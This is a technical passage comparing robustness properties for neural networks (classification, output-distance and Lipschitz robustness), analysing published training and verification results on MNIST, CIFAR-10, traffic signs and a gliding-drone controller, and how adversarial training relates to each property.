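On MNIST, with a target of 90%, Bungert and colleagues' method gave 36.2% accuracy under a PGD attack of Euclidean radius 2. Ordinary training gave 25.3%, and a penalty on the size of the weights gave 24.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack rose from 1.9% to 13.0%, while accuracy on undisturbed images fell from 92.0% to 88.9%. For each method, they tested the checkpoint that did best against the attack during training. They don't report the ratios of the trained networks, so the experiments show better classification under attack but not how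 far the output change fell.

### The glider controller

In their 2025 paper, Flinkow and colleagues trained a network directly for LR. The network controls a small gliding drone, which steers by shifting its centre of mass. The network takes six numbers that describe the drone's speed, pitch and position, and returns a position for the centre of mass between 0.181 and 0.193. The drone should follow a straight line downwards, and the network had to satisfy LR with L = 0.3 near that line.

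The inner search used 50 steps and 80 random restarts. Because the network predicts a number rather than a class, the table gives root-mean-square error instead of accuracy.

| Measure | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.00036 | 0.00185 | 0.00217 |
| Constraint accuracy (random samples) | 57.81% | 100% | 100% |
| Constraint security (attack) | 0% | 71.88% | 93.75% |

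Training for LR made a large difference under attack, but it multiplied the prediction error by five with DL2 and by six with fuzzy logic, from 3% of the controller's output range to 15% and 18%. If the correct outputs were spread evenly over that range, a controller that always returned the midpoint would satisfy LR perfectly and have an error of about 0.0035. The networks trained for LR have more than half that error. Training for the other three properties in the same study, which limit the output in particular situations, multiplied the error by 1.8 to 3.4.

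The percentages make the gap between DL2 and fuzzy logic look more certain than it is. All the percentages in this case study are multiples of 1/64, so the test probably used only 64 inputs, which would make the counts 46 for DL2 and 60 for fuzzy logic. The fuzzy network also has the larger prediction error, so part of its advantage may come from a flatter output.

It is also hard to tell how strict L = 0.3 is. If the network's output stays between 0.181 and 0.193, it can change by at most 0.012. L = 0.3 allows that much change at a distance of 0.04, so only inputs closer to the anchor than that could violate LR, as in the ramp example. Yet 42% of random samples violated it in the baseline network. Either the output leaves its normal range on unfamiliar inputs, or the constraint uses rescaled numbers, and the paper doesn't say which.

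### One random neighbour instead of a search

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* replaces the search with one random neighbour y, the training image x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. The penalty for the pair is

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L² · ‖x − y‖²)

where φ(x) is the embedding, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final classification layer. Training adds λ times this penalty to the cross-entropy, at the cost of one more forward pass per batch.

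On MNIST the paper uses σ = 0.1 and L = 0.032. In 784 dimensions, the Euclidean length of the noise is close to 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, with a standard deviation of 0.07. About 95% of neighbours lie between 2.66 and 2.94 from the image, so training almost never tests shorter distances. At 2.8 the permitted change in the embedding is 0.032 × 2.8, or about 0.09. The penalty is therefore close to an SR penalty on the embedding with δ = 0.09, applied in random directions at a single distance.

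Squaring the two terms further reduces the influence of close neighbours. For the function with w = 3 and L = 2, the slope of the squared penalty with respect to w is 0.06 at distance 0.1 and 0.0006 at distance 0.01. With σ = 0.1 this has little effect, since there are no close neighbours. A larger σ makes the penalty easier to satisfy, because the permitted change keeps growing with distance while the embedding moves less and less, so the penalty falls to zero for more pairs.

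The share of violations depended heavily on λ and on the dataset. The figures below come from the random pairs in the last round of training. (Imagenette is a small set of photographs in ten classes.)

| Dataset | λ | Pairs that violate the bound | Mean ratio | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 86.7% | 0.049 | 98.47% |
| | 10 | 25.2% | 0.028 | 98.32% |
| | 100 | 4.1% | 0.021 | 98.08% |
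| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100.0% | 0.200 | 78.12% |
| | 10 | 95.2% | 0.081 | 75.54% |
| | 100 | 40.1% | 0.034 | 67.00% |
| Imagenette | 1 | 98.3% | 0.103 | 76.36% |
| | 10 | 55.1% | 0.041 | 66.49% |
| | 100 | 13.1% | 0.023 | 30.69% |

The main experiments use λ = 10, where a quarter of the random pairs on MNIST and nearly all of those on CIFAR-10 still break the bound. A search for the worst pairs would find much larger violations. If the MNIST network is nearly linear over the distance in question, its steepest direction is between 7 and 28 times as steep as a typical random direction. The factor is 28 if the 16-entry embedding responds to only one input direction, and 7 if it responds equally to 16 perpendicular ones. A mean ratio of 0.028 then implies a maximum between 0.2 and 0.8, although the penalty's bound is 0.032.

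The penalty made some classifiers harder to attack. The most robust MNIST model assigns each image to the class of the nearest prototype, a learned example image, in the embedding space. With the penalty, it kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.2, while every model without the penalty fell to nearly zero. The mean Euclidean disturbance an attack needed to change the class rose from 1.57 to 2.93 on MNIST but stayed at 0.194 on CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that the type of classifier mattered more than the penalty.

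L itself probably contributed little to the gains. Training with L = 0, where the penalty is simply the squared change in the embedding, produced nearly the same loss curves as training with L = 0.032. The bound also leaves out the final layer, so a network can satisfy a bound ten times stricter without changing its logits by dividing its embedding by ten and multiplying the final layer's weights by ten. Only a slight penalty on large weights discourages this. On MNIST, however, the attacks did need larger disturbances, so training must have done more than rescale the embedding.

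### Penalising the slope at the anchor

As x approaches the anchor x̂ along a direction u of length 1, the ratio of output change to input change approaches ‖J(x̂)u‖, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of the outputs' partial derivatives. The largest singular value of J(x̂) is the highest value of this limit in any direction. A penalty on the Jacobian therefore covers all directions at once. According to Terjék, some researchers on generative networks preferred it to a penalty on pairs of inputs for this reason.

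The Jacobian penalty detects the ramp that PGD missed, because the slope at the anchor is 50. But it measures the slope only at the anchor. If the score stayed flat for the first 0.001 and rose by 0.1 over the next 0.002, the Jacobian at the anchor would be zero, although the ratio of output change to input change would reach 33 at distance 0.003. Xu and Sivaranjani compute guaranteed upper bounds on the steepness within a region, and these approach the norm of the Jacobian at the centre only when the region is small enough.

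Jacobian penalties have another limitation in ReLU networks. Within each linear region, the Jacobian depends on the weights but not on the biases, which determine where the regions begin and end. A Jacobian penalty can lower the slope at the anchor, but its gradient with respect to the biases is zero, so it doesn't adjust them to move a nearby steep region further away. A penalty on a pair of inputs does affect the biases when the two inputs lie in different regions.

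For a network with ten logits and 784 pixels, the Jacobian J has 7,840 entries. Computing it takes one backward pass per logit, so some methods instead estimate its size from random combinations of the outputs. The Gaussian-neighbour penalty comes close to such an estimate when σ is small and L = 0, because the average squared output change is then σ² times the sum of the squared entries of J. That sum limits the steepest slope, but it can be equally large for one very steep direction and for many moderately steep ones.

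### Building the bound into the network

A network can also have a known Lipschitz constant by design. A linear layer stretches distances by at most a factor of the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and ReLU doesn't stretch them. The product of the layers' constants is therefore a valid L for the whole network. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the network, and multiplying its output by 10 gives L = 10. A slope of 50 like the one in the ramp example then can't occur, and LR holds around every anchor and for every ε, so training needs no inner search or constraint loss.

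Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways of keeping the layers within their limit:

- A penalty in the loss pulls each weight matrix W towards one that preserves lengths, for example by penalising the squared entries of WᵀW − I. The matrix gets close but rarely reaches the target, so the bound holds only approximately.
- A formula converts unrestricted parameters into a permitted matrix. The simplest one divides W by its largest singular value.
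- The optimiser itself moves only among length-preserving matrices, so every step of training respects the bound.

The drawback is that the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can exceed the network's true constant, which Bungert and colleagues illustrate with the absolute value. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The true constant is 1, but each of the two layers has a constant of √2, so the product is 2. Dividing both layers' weights by √2 reduces the product to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2, whose slope is only half of what the bound allows.

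The GroupSort activation, which Brau and colleagues describe, avoids this waste by sorting the values within small groups of neurons. For example, a network with GroupSort can compute |x| exactly. A first layer with constant 1 turns x into x/√2 and −x/√2, GroupSort puts the larger value first, and a second layer with constant 1 subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2. Connections that carry a layer's input past the layer also help, since networks with them can approximate any single-output function with constant 1, even with ReLU.

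Chiron and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different fixed values of L. They measured accuracy under an attack of Euclidean radius 0.5. They also measured certified accuracy at radius 0.14, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the margin and L guarantee that no change within that radius alters the predicted class.

| L | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
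|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 55.89% |
| 4 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
| 16 | 85.49% | 46.14% | 47.20% |
| 32 | 86.73% | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 0.77% |

Rescaling a trained network's logits changes neither its predictions nor its guaranteed radius, but L matters during training because cross-entropy depends on the scale. With a small L, the network can't become confident, so the loss keeps pushing for larger margins even on images it already classifies correctly. With a large L, those images soon contribute almost nothing, and the loss concentrates on the difficult ones. At L = 128, a guarantee at radius 0.14 requires a margin of more than 25, which hardly any image reaches. But a smaller L doesn't always help, since L = 1 gives worse results than L = 4 in every column.

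Chiron and colleagues also adjust L during training. After each pass through the data, they compute the temperature that would make the network's confidence match its accuracy on held-out images, and divide L by it. This lowers L if the network is overconfident and raises it if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, starting values from 0.01 to 10 all led to an L of about 35. The resulting network had 86.59% accuracy without an attack and 43.29% under attack, similar to the network with L fixed at 32.

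A bound by construction also depends on correct arithmetic. Many implementations estimate the largest singular value by repeated multiplication, which approaches the true value from below. If they stop early and underestimate every layer's value by 10%, a ten-layer network can have a Lipschitz constant almost three times the intended bound. Brau and colleagues report that a formal check of one well-known certifier uncovered flaws that an attacker could exploit. One network was certified on 98.42% of the MNIST test images, but an attack found adversarial examples within the certified radius for most of them.

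## Does training for one property deliver the others?

In 2022, Casadio and colleagues tested whether networks trained for one property also had the others. On each of two datasets, they trained one network for strong classification robustness (SCR), one for output-distance robustness (SR), one for Lipschitz robustness (LR) and one without a constraint. They then attacked the networks and checked which properties the verifier Marabou could prove.

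The experiments used Fashion-MNIST and a reduced set of German traffic signs. The traffic-sign set had 12,660 training images and 4,170 test images in ten classes, all in greyscale at 48 × 48 pixels. The networks had one hidden layer of ReLU units and ten outputs, limited to the range −100 to 100. Training used ε = 0.1, with η = 0.52 for SCR, δ = 10 for SR and L = 10 for LR, and measured distance by the largest change in any coordinate. Both training and the attacks used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for violations. The attacks were run on networks with 100 hidden units. The verifier Marabou checked networks with 30 hidden units on 200 test images.

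On Fashion-MNIST, Marabou proved each property for the following shares of images:

| Network trained for | Classification robustness (CR) | SR, δ = 10 | LR, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 2.0% | 65.8% | 0% |
| LR | 34.0% | 100% | 0% |

For the networks without a constraint, the shares were between 0% and 1.5%. On the traffic signs, training for LR gave SR for 97% of images. Marabou didn't prove LR for any image with any network on either dataset.

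Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for the stronger property gives better results, because LR implies SR. But if the 0% figure is right, the network trained for LR doesn't have LR, so the implication can't explain why it has SR. In that case, something else about the training made the output more stable.

### Accuracy and attacks

Training for LR cost little accuracy. In their 2021 preprint, Casadio and colleagues give these figures for networks with 100 hidden units:

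| Training | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Extra images with random disturbances | 88.6% | 92.8% |
| Extra images from a one-step attack | 88.8% | 94.5% |
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 83.5% |
| SCR | 88.1% | 91.9% |
| SR | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| LR | 86.6% | 93.1% |

The preprint defined SR and LR relative to the label, so these figures are only a rough guide to the accuracy of the smaller networks that Marabou checked. They do show that standard adversarial training reduced accuracy the most. The preprint reports a loss of 11 percentage points, but that is the gap from the network trained with extra images from a one-step attack. On traffic signs, standard adversarial training scored 8.9 points below the network trained without a constraint.

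Random samples did not help compare the networks, because SR held on 100% of them and SCR on more than 98%, but attacks revealed differences. The network trained for LR withstood both SR and LR attacks better than the network trained for SR, though both did worst against LR attacks. Training for either SR or SCR gave no extra protection against attacks on the other.

Standard adversarial training protected slightly better against SR attacks than training for SR did. Training on extra images with random disturbances had made the small networks easier to attack. It helped an 18-layer convolutional network, but less than any of the other methods did. Casadio and colleagues did not verify the networks trained with extra images or adversarial training, so the evidence for these methods comes only from attacks.

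### The kind of property or its strictness?

At ε = 0.1, L = 10 limits the output change at least ten times more tightly than δ = 10 everywhere in the ball, so the experiment changed both the kind of property and its strictness. It could have matched the two limits by using L = 100 with δ = 10, or L = 10 with δ = 1.

A simple model shows how much strictness alone could explain. Suppose the network is linear within the ball, and let S be the sum of a logit's absolute slopes over all pixels. The worst disturbance moves every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the logit, and so changes it by 0.1 · S. If S is the same for every logit, the outcomes are:

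| S | Largest output change | LR, L = 10 | SR, δ = 10 | Margin that guarantees CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | holds | holds | above 1.6 |
| 12 | 1.2 | fails | holds | above 2.4 |
| 60 | 6 | fails | holds | above 12 |
| 150 | 15 | fails | fails | above 30 |

By the margin rule, the last column is twice the largest output change.

SR training with δ = 10 stops penalising the network once S falls to 100, while LR training continues until S falls to 10. A network that stops at S = 12 would fail LR everywhere, satisfy SR everywhere and satisfy CR for images with a moderate margin, which matches the row for LR training. A network that stops just below S = 100 would also satisfy SR, but the rule would guarantee CR only for images with margins of about 20 or more. The cross-entropy of a ten-class network is at most 0.00000002 at a margin of 20, so the prediction loss does almost nothing to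 increase margins that far.

So the model explains the rise in CR from 2.0% to 34.0%, which surprised Casadio and colleagues. They write that the rise neither contradicts nor follows from their theoretical analysis. It follows once the comparison includes the margin, although LR alone guarantees nothing about the class.

Part of the improvement in SR may come from smaller logits, which make SR easier to satisfy without changing any prediction. Rescaling the logits doesn't affect CR, so the 34.0% for CR means that LR training must have done more than shrink them.

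How firm is that number? It stands for 68 of 200 images, compared with 4 for SR training, and the choice of images can't explain a gap that wide. The choice of random seed might explain some of it, because the study reports one network per setting, and the verified share for CR varied widely between seeds in the 2026 experiments by Flinkow and colleagues. (The 65.8% for SR isn't a whole number of images out of 200. It would fit 131 out of 199, so Marabou may have left one image undecided.)

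One could separate the two explanations by training four networks, two for SR (δ = 1 and δ = 10) and two for LR (L = 10 and L = 100), and verifying each against all four limits. The network with δ = 1 would probably do about as well as the one with L = 10, since their losses are identical whenever the inner search ends at the edge of the ball. Until someone runs this test, the 2022 results support training with a tighter limit than the one eventually required, but they don't show that the tighter limit has to be Lipschitz.

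### The threshold of 0.52

SCR was supposed to be a stronger version of CR, just as LR was of SR. Training for SCR raised the share of images with verified CR, but according to Casadio and colleagues the effect was an order of magnitude smaller than the effect of LR training on SR. Training for LR produced more CR than training for SCR did.

The threshold may be the cause. Fischer and colleagues chose 0.52 for probabilities, where it guarantees the class. Casadio and colleagues kept 0.52 but left out the softmax layer because Marabou couldn't handle it, so they applied the threshold to logits, where it guarantees nothing about the class.

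The paper's description isn't entirely consistent, though. Its theoretical comparison assumes a softmax layer, and its formula for cross-entropy takes the logarithm of each output, which is impossible for a negative score. The training code must therefore have applied softmax at least for the prediction loss. If it did so for the constraint too, SCR would imply CR after all. The weak result would then suggest a problem with the search, which can get stuck at the anchor because DL2's hinge has a flat region.

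### Why no network satisfied LR

LR has to hold at every distance from the anchor, however small. Suppose each pixel moves by a tiny amount t in the direction that raises one particular logit. If g_k is that logit's slope along pixel k, then

change in the logit ≈ t · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g₇₈₄|) and permitted change = 10 · t

The distance t cancels, so each logit's absolute slopes at the anchor can add up to at most 10, or an average of 0.013 per pixel over 784 pixels. For the traffic signs, which have 2,304 pixels, the average can be at most 0.0043.

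The networks without a constraint were probably far from this. Marabou proved SR for at most 1.5% of their images. If most of the other images really violate SR, some logit changes by more than 10 within a distance of 0.1 of each violating image. The absolute values of that logit's slopes must then add up to more than 100 somewhere in the ball, so training for LR has to make the network at least ten times flatter there.

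A network fails LR on every image whether its slopes add up to 10.1 or 1,000 at every anchor, so a score of 0% doesn't show how close training came. Computing the sum at the anchor takes only one backward pass per logit and would show whether LR training brought the network near its target. The LR loss also does little to correct near misses, because its weight was only 0.2, compared with 1 for the prediction loss, and the gradient of its hinge shrinks as x gets closer to the anchor.

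### What a solver has to encode

The 0% could also be partly an artefact of the verification query. A verifier such as Marabou searches the ball for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and once the solver fixes the state of every unit, the network is linear and the search becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The difficulty is the number of combinations of states, which is about a billion for 30 hidden units and about 10³⁰ for 100.

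Wurm sets out what the query must contain besides these on/off choices. The ball is simple in every case, because each pixel stays within ε of its anchor value.

The query for classification robustness (CR) contains one copy of the network and tests whether any other class scores higher than the true class. With ten classes, there are nine others to check.

For SR, Wurm uses two copies of the network, one for the anchor and one for x, and checks whether any output differs between them by more than δ. Each of the ten logits can rise or fall, so there are 20 cases. Because the anchor is fixed, one can also compute its ten outputs in advance and insert them as constants, which makes the anchor's copy unnecessary.

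LR needs the input distance as well. When distance is the largest change in any pixel, a rise in logit i breaks LR if, for every pixel k,

f_i(x) − f_i(x̂) > L · (x_k − x̂_k) and f_i(x) − f_i(x̂) > L · (x̂_k − x_k)

For 784 pixels, that makes 1,568 linear inequalities, and a fall in the logit needs the same number. The output change must exceed all of these limits together, so the solver doesn't have to try the pixels one at a time. But each inequality contains both an input and an output, which some verification tools don't accept.

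The ">" sign also matters because both sides of every inequality are zero at the anchor. A solver that only accepts "≥" would therefore report the anchor itself as a counterexample for any network. Wurm's proof allows for strict inequalities, but Casadio and colleagues don't describe how they encoded LR. Such an error would produce the 0% they report for every network on both datasets.

Their attacks suggest that this explanation is incomplete, because they also found more violations of LR than of any other property. Still, the network trained for LR withstood LR attacks more often than the one trained for SR, so the attack must have failed on some images. Either it missed violations on those images, or Marabou's query was too strict, or the smaller verified networks behaved differently. A constant network would be a good control because it satisfies LR perfectly, so if the query rejects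 it, the query is wrong.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) builds controls of this type for CR. One of its constructions stacks D layers that each shrink distances by a factor λ below 1, so a disturbance of size ε is at most λ^D · ε when it reaches the final layer. The true class's logit equals a chosen margin at the anchor, and all other logits are fixed at zero. If the margin exceeds λ^D · ε times the sum of the final layer's absolute weights, CR holds, and any counterexample a verifier reports is a mistake. With λ = 0.5, five layers, ε = 0.1 and absolute weights that sum to 10, any margin above 0.03125 is enough.

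Wurm shows that all three properties are co-NP-complete under largest-coordinate distance, because a violation is easy to confirm but finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT. Given the state of each unit and the output that breaks the limit, a single linear program can confirm a violation. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n logical clauses can all be true at once. Wurm builds a network whose output can reach n if they can, and never exceeds n − 1 otherwise. The network's lowest output is zero, so deciding whether its output ever varies by more than n − ½ also solves 3-SAT.

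Further conversions extend this result to CR, and from CR to SR with δ = 0. When the output may not change at all, SR and LR are the same requirement, so LR is just as hard. Euclidean distance makes the constraints quadratic, so Wurm's argument that violations are easy to confirm no longer works. Wurm leaves open whether LR is co-NP-complete when distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates.

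Brau and colleagues point out that networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound don't need the solver, because the margin and the bound are enough to certify a radius.

### LR on the glider

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) also trained for LR and then verified a different property. They studied the same gliding drone as Flinkow and colleagues (2025), but with a tiny controller with six inputs and layers of 6, 4 and 1 ReLU units. They chose LR because it is stronger than SR, and added to the prediction loss the highest ratio of output change to input change that PGD could find.

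They had planned to verify LR too, but they couldn't include the input distance in the formula that they gave to Marabou. They therefore checked a fixed limit instead:

‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L* / ε, for every x in the ε-ball

As Kessler and colleagues acknowledge, this is SR with δ = L*/ε. It is far looser than LR, which allows a change of only L* · ε at the edge of the ball. That is smaller by a factor of ε², so at ε = 0.001 the verified limit was a million times looser than the one LR implies.

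Here are their results, with the limit written as δ and without the rows in which Marabou proved the property for every point it checked:

| ε | δ = L*/ε | Ordinary training | Training for LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | timed out | 92.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | timed out | 13.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | timed out | 0% |

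Training for LR helped a little wherever a comparison is possible. But the percentages depend almost entirely on δ and hardly on the size of the ball, which is odd for a robustness property. A violation with ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.1 requires a slope above 1,000, and ordinary training supposedly produced one at 3.9% of the points. This is probably because the published specification uses the recorded training output as the reference, rather than the network's own output at the anchor. In a very small ball, the test would then mainly measure whether the prediction is within δ of the correct value, so the gains from LR training may be gains in accuracy.

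A series of ordinary SR queries can work around the solver's limitation while staying closer to LR. SR with δ = 0.5 on a ball of radius 0.1 guarantees L = 10 for every distance from 0.05 to 0.1, because LR allows a change of at least 0.5 there. SR with δ = 0.25 on a ball of radius 0.05 covers distances from 0.025 to 0.05, and each further query halves both δ and the radius. Once the ball is so small that no ReLU unit switches inside it, the slopes at the anchor determine whether LR holds there. The method never accepts a network that violates LR, but it can reject one that satisfies it, because its limits are up to twice as tight as necessary.

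Kessler and colleagues also tested whether LR training improved the steering. One property required the controller to pitch the drone down whenever it was more than a certain distance above its target line. Marabou could prove this for distances of 46 or more with ordinary training and 30 or more with LR training. Among the networks trained for the steering properties themselves, the one trained with DL2 also reached 30 and the one trained with Gödel logic reached 27, so LR training did nearly as well as the best of them. For the matching property below the line, the minimum distance was 42 for every network. Kessler and colleagues note that distances this large are of no practical use.

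In a separate analysis of the whole flight, the controller trained for Lipschitz robustness brought the drone to within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds from every starting height in the tested range, but the ordinary controller did not. The paper cautions that the two controllers may simply differ in how well they learned to steer.

### Later evidence

No later study seems to have repeated the 2022 cross-test with matched thresholds. Flinkow and colleagues (2025) cite the 2022 study when they describe LR as the strongest form of robustness, and they give this as a reason to train the glider's controller for LR. But they attacked each network only on the property it was trained for, and verified none of them. Flinkow and colleagues (2026) verified their networks, including those trained for SCR and for CR, but again only on the property each was trained for.

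Other experiments train a network for flatness and then test its predicted class. Xu and Sivaranjani compared an ordinary MNIST network with one trained with a Jacobian penalty. They computed guaranteed upper bounds on the steepness around test images, for radii from 1/2 down to 1/256, and ran Euclidean PGD attacks at the same scales. The bounds and the attacks' success rates followed the same pattern. This agrees with the rise in CR after LR training in 2022, but it doesn't settle how SR and LR compare, because neither network was trained with a fixed limit on output distance.

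## What does standard adversarial training already cover, and what does it miss?

Standard adversarial training looks for the input in the ε-ball with the highest cross-entropy against the true label, then changes the weights to lower the cross-entropy at that input. Researchers disagree on which robustness property this trains for.

Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues wrote in their 2021 preprint that standard adversarial training optimises output-distance robustness (SR). Their SR formula measured the distance from the output at x to the label, using the training loss as the distance. In the 2022 version, they measure the distance to the output at the anchor instead, but they keep the claim. A table in that version links adversarial training only to SR, not to classification robustness (CR), strong classification robustness (SCR) or Lipschitz robustness (LR).

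In their 2025 paper, Flinkow and colleagues combine two descriptions of adversarial training. The search finds an input where the output has moved by more than δ, and the weight update then trains the network to classify that input correctly. Their formula, however, contains only the loss against the label. Brau and colleagues describe the method as minimising the worst loss in the ball, and they don't mention SR in that description.

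### What a low worst-case loss guarantees

The cross-entropy at x is −log p_c(x), where p_c is the true class's probability. Let t be an upper limit on the cross-entropy in the ball around one data point. Then for every x in the ball

−log p_c(x) ≤ t, which is the same as p_c(x) ≥ e^(−t)

The second inequality is SCR on probabilities with η = e^(−t). The two inequalities are equivalent, so limiting the worst-case cross-entropy to t is the same as requiring SCR with this η. For example, η = 0.52 corresponds to a loss of 0.654.

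If the worst-case loss is below log 2, or about 0.693, the true class has more than half the probability everywhere in the ball, so classification robustness holds. With ten classes, it fails if the worst-case loss is above log 10, or about 2.30, because somewhere in the ball the true class's probability is below 0.1 and another class's is above 0.1. Between these two values, the prediction can be right or wrong. For example, probabilities of 0.49 for the true class and 0.51 for one rival give the wrong class with a loss of 0.71, while probabilities of 0.19 for the true class and 0.09 for each of the nine others give the right class with a higher loss of 1.66.

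SR on probabilities comes with SCR. If the true class's probability stays between η and 1, it can't move by more than 1 − η. The other classes share at most 1 − η between them, so none of their probabilities can move by more than that either. SR therefore holds with δ = 1 − e^(−t), if output distance is the largest change in any probability. (For Euclidean distance the limit is √2 times larger, since probability can move from one wrong class to another.)

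| Highest cross-entropy in the ball | True class's probability is at least | No probability moves by more than | CR guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | yes |
| 0.051 | 0.95 | 0.05 | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | yes |
| 0.654 | 0.52 | 0.48 | yes |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.78 | no |

So a strict δ requires a much lower loss than CR does. In the 2025 MNIST experiment, δ = 0.05 corresponds to a worst-case loss of 0.051, less than a thirteenth of the limit for CR.

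### How far the two wordings are right

The 2021 preprint's claim is correct under its own definition of SR, which is equivalent to SCR. If the distance to the label is the cross-entropy, keeping it below δ is SCR with η = e^(−δ). The same holds for an ordinary distance, such as the largest difference between the probabilities and the label. The label gives the true class 1 and every other class 0, so this difference is 1 − p_c, and keeping it below δ is SCR with η = 1 − δ.

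This link no longer holds under the 2022 definition, because the loss in standard adversarial training doesn't contain the output at the anchor. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.2 everywhere in the ball. SR holds with δ = 0, and the SR loss is zero. But the cross-entropy is 1.61 throughout the ball, with a slope of −0.8 along the true class's logit, so adversarial training still changes the weights strongly. Standard adversarial training therefore penalises a network that is stable but wrong, which Casadio and colleagues object to in constraint losses.

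Their table is also hard to reconcile with their argument that how a training method chooses disturbed inputs is independent of the property it trains for. The table links data augmentation to CR and adversarial training to SR, yet both methods train the network to give disturbed inputs their original label. They differ in whether they choose those inputs at random or by attack.

There is still some truth in the link to SR, because the worst-case loss splits into two parts:

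highest cross-entropy in the ball = cross-entropy at the anchor + largest rise from there

The adversarial training loss has two parts. The first is the ordinary prediction loss, and the second measures how far the true class's probability falls, on a logarithmic scale. If the probability falls from 0.90 at the anchor to 0.60 elsewhere, the first part is 0.11 and the second is 0.41. A rise from 0.55 to 0.95 adds nothing to the second part, although it violates SR with δ = 0.1. TRADES also separates prediction from stability, but its stability term counts both rises and falls and has an adjustable weight.

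The implication from stability to a low loss is stronger. If no logit moves by more than δ, no other logit gains more than 2δ on that of the true class, so the cross-entropy rises by at most 2δ. A network with a loss of 0.05 at the anchor and SR on logits with δ = 0.1 has a worst-case loss of at most 0.25, which guarantees CR. *Does Order Matter* (Mandal, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for the squared error of a network with one output and Lipschitz constant L. If the average squared error on the original data is R and the attack radius is ρ, the average worst-case error is at most (√R + Lρ)². With R = 0.01, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, this bound is 0.04.

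If the loss at the anchor is low and perturbations change the output little enough, the loss on perturbed inputs is also low, which is the goal of adversarial training. But when the outputs are logits, a low loss on perturbed inputs doesn't guarantee a small output change.

### Output changes that leave the loss low

A two-class network might have logits (4, 0) at the anchor and (104, 100) at another input in the ball. The margin is 4 at both inputs, so the cross-entropy is 0.018 at both, but each logit has moved by 100, so SR on logits fails for any δ below 100. Adversarial training provides no gradient against such a shift, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the cross-entropy unchanged.

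Adversarial training can even make the logits less stable. Suppose the logits are linear within the ball, and let M be the margin at the anchor and S the sum of the margin's absolute slopes over all pixels. The worst disturbance lowers the margin by εS, so for two classes

highest cross-entropy = log(1 + exp(−(M − εS)))

With M = 3, S = 20 and ε = 0.1, the lowest margin is 1 and the loss is 0.31. Doubling all the logits gives M = 6 and S = 40, which raises the lowest margin to 2 and reduces the loss to 0.13, although the network is now twice as steep.

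When M is greater than εS, no perturbation in the ball can change the class, and larger logits lower the loss. In this example, doubling the logits also makes the probabilities more stable. The true class's probability falls from 0.998 to 0.88 after the doubling, compared with a fall from 0.95 to 0.73 before it.

The loss also doesn't depend on how abruptly the output changes. Suppose the true class's probability falls from 0.90 at the anchor to 0.60 within a distance of 0.001, then stays at 0.60 up to the edge of the ball. The worst-case loss is 0.51, so the predicted class doesn't change and the network satisfies SCR with η = 0.52. But the slope is 300, so LR fails for any L below 300. If the probability fell evenly over the full radius of 0.1, the slope would be 3, and the worst-case loss would still be 0.51.

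A low loss limits the height of such a step but not its steepness. At distance r from the anchor, the ratio of output change to input change is at most (1 − e^(−t))/r. On probabilities, the LR inequality therefore holds at every distance of at least

(1 − e^(−t)) / L

For t = 0.1 and L = 10, this distance is 0.0095. In a ball with ε = 0.1, adversarial training with that loss would cover LR everywhere except in the innermost tenth of the radius. No positive t covers all of the rest, because a step of height 1 − e^(−t) can lie arbitrarily close to the anchor.

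### Measured slopes

Adversarial training makes networks much less steep, even though its loss doesn't require this. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the effect on four image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). For each test image, they searched the ball around it for the highest ratio of output change to input change, using ten gradient steps of size ε/5, and averaged the ratios. Output change is the sum of the changes in all outputs, and input change is the largest change in any pixel. Because the measurement compares each input with the test image (the anchor), it estimates the L in LR rather than a constant for all pairs of inputs.

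The table shows the average ratio and the accuracy under a PGD attack. (SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from a subset of the classes in the large ImageNet collection.)

| Dataset | ε | Ratio, ordinary training | Ratio, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, ordinary | Accuracy under attack, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network | 0.1 | 67.25 | 8.84 | 59.83% | 97.21% |
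| SVHN | 0.031 | 149.82 | 16.51 | 2.66% | 54.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 425.71 | 26.23 | 0.00% | 43.51% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 32,228.51 | 287.97 | 7.89% | 82.25% |

The ratio fell by a factor of about 8 on MNIST and 112 on Restricted ImageNet. These figures are probably for logits, because probabilities can change by at most 2 in total, which would limit their ratio to 400 at the edge of a ball with radius 0.005 and to 2,000 after a single step of 0.001. The search may miss the steepest input, so the true averages may be higher.

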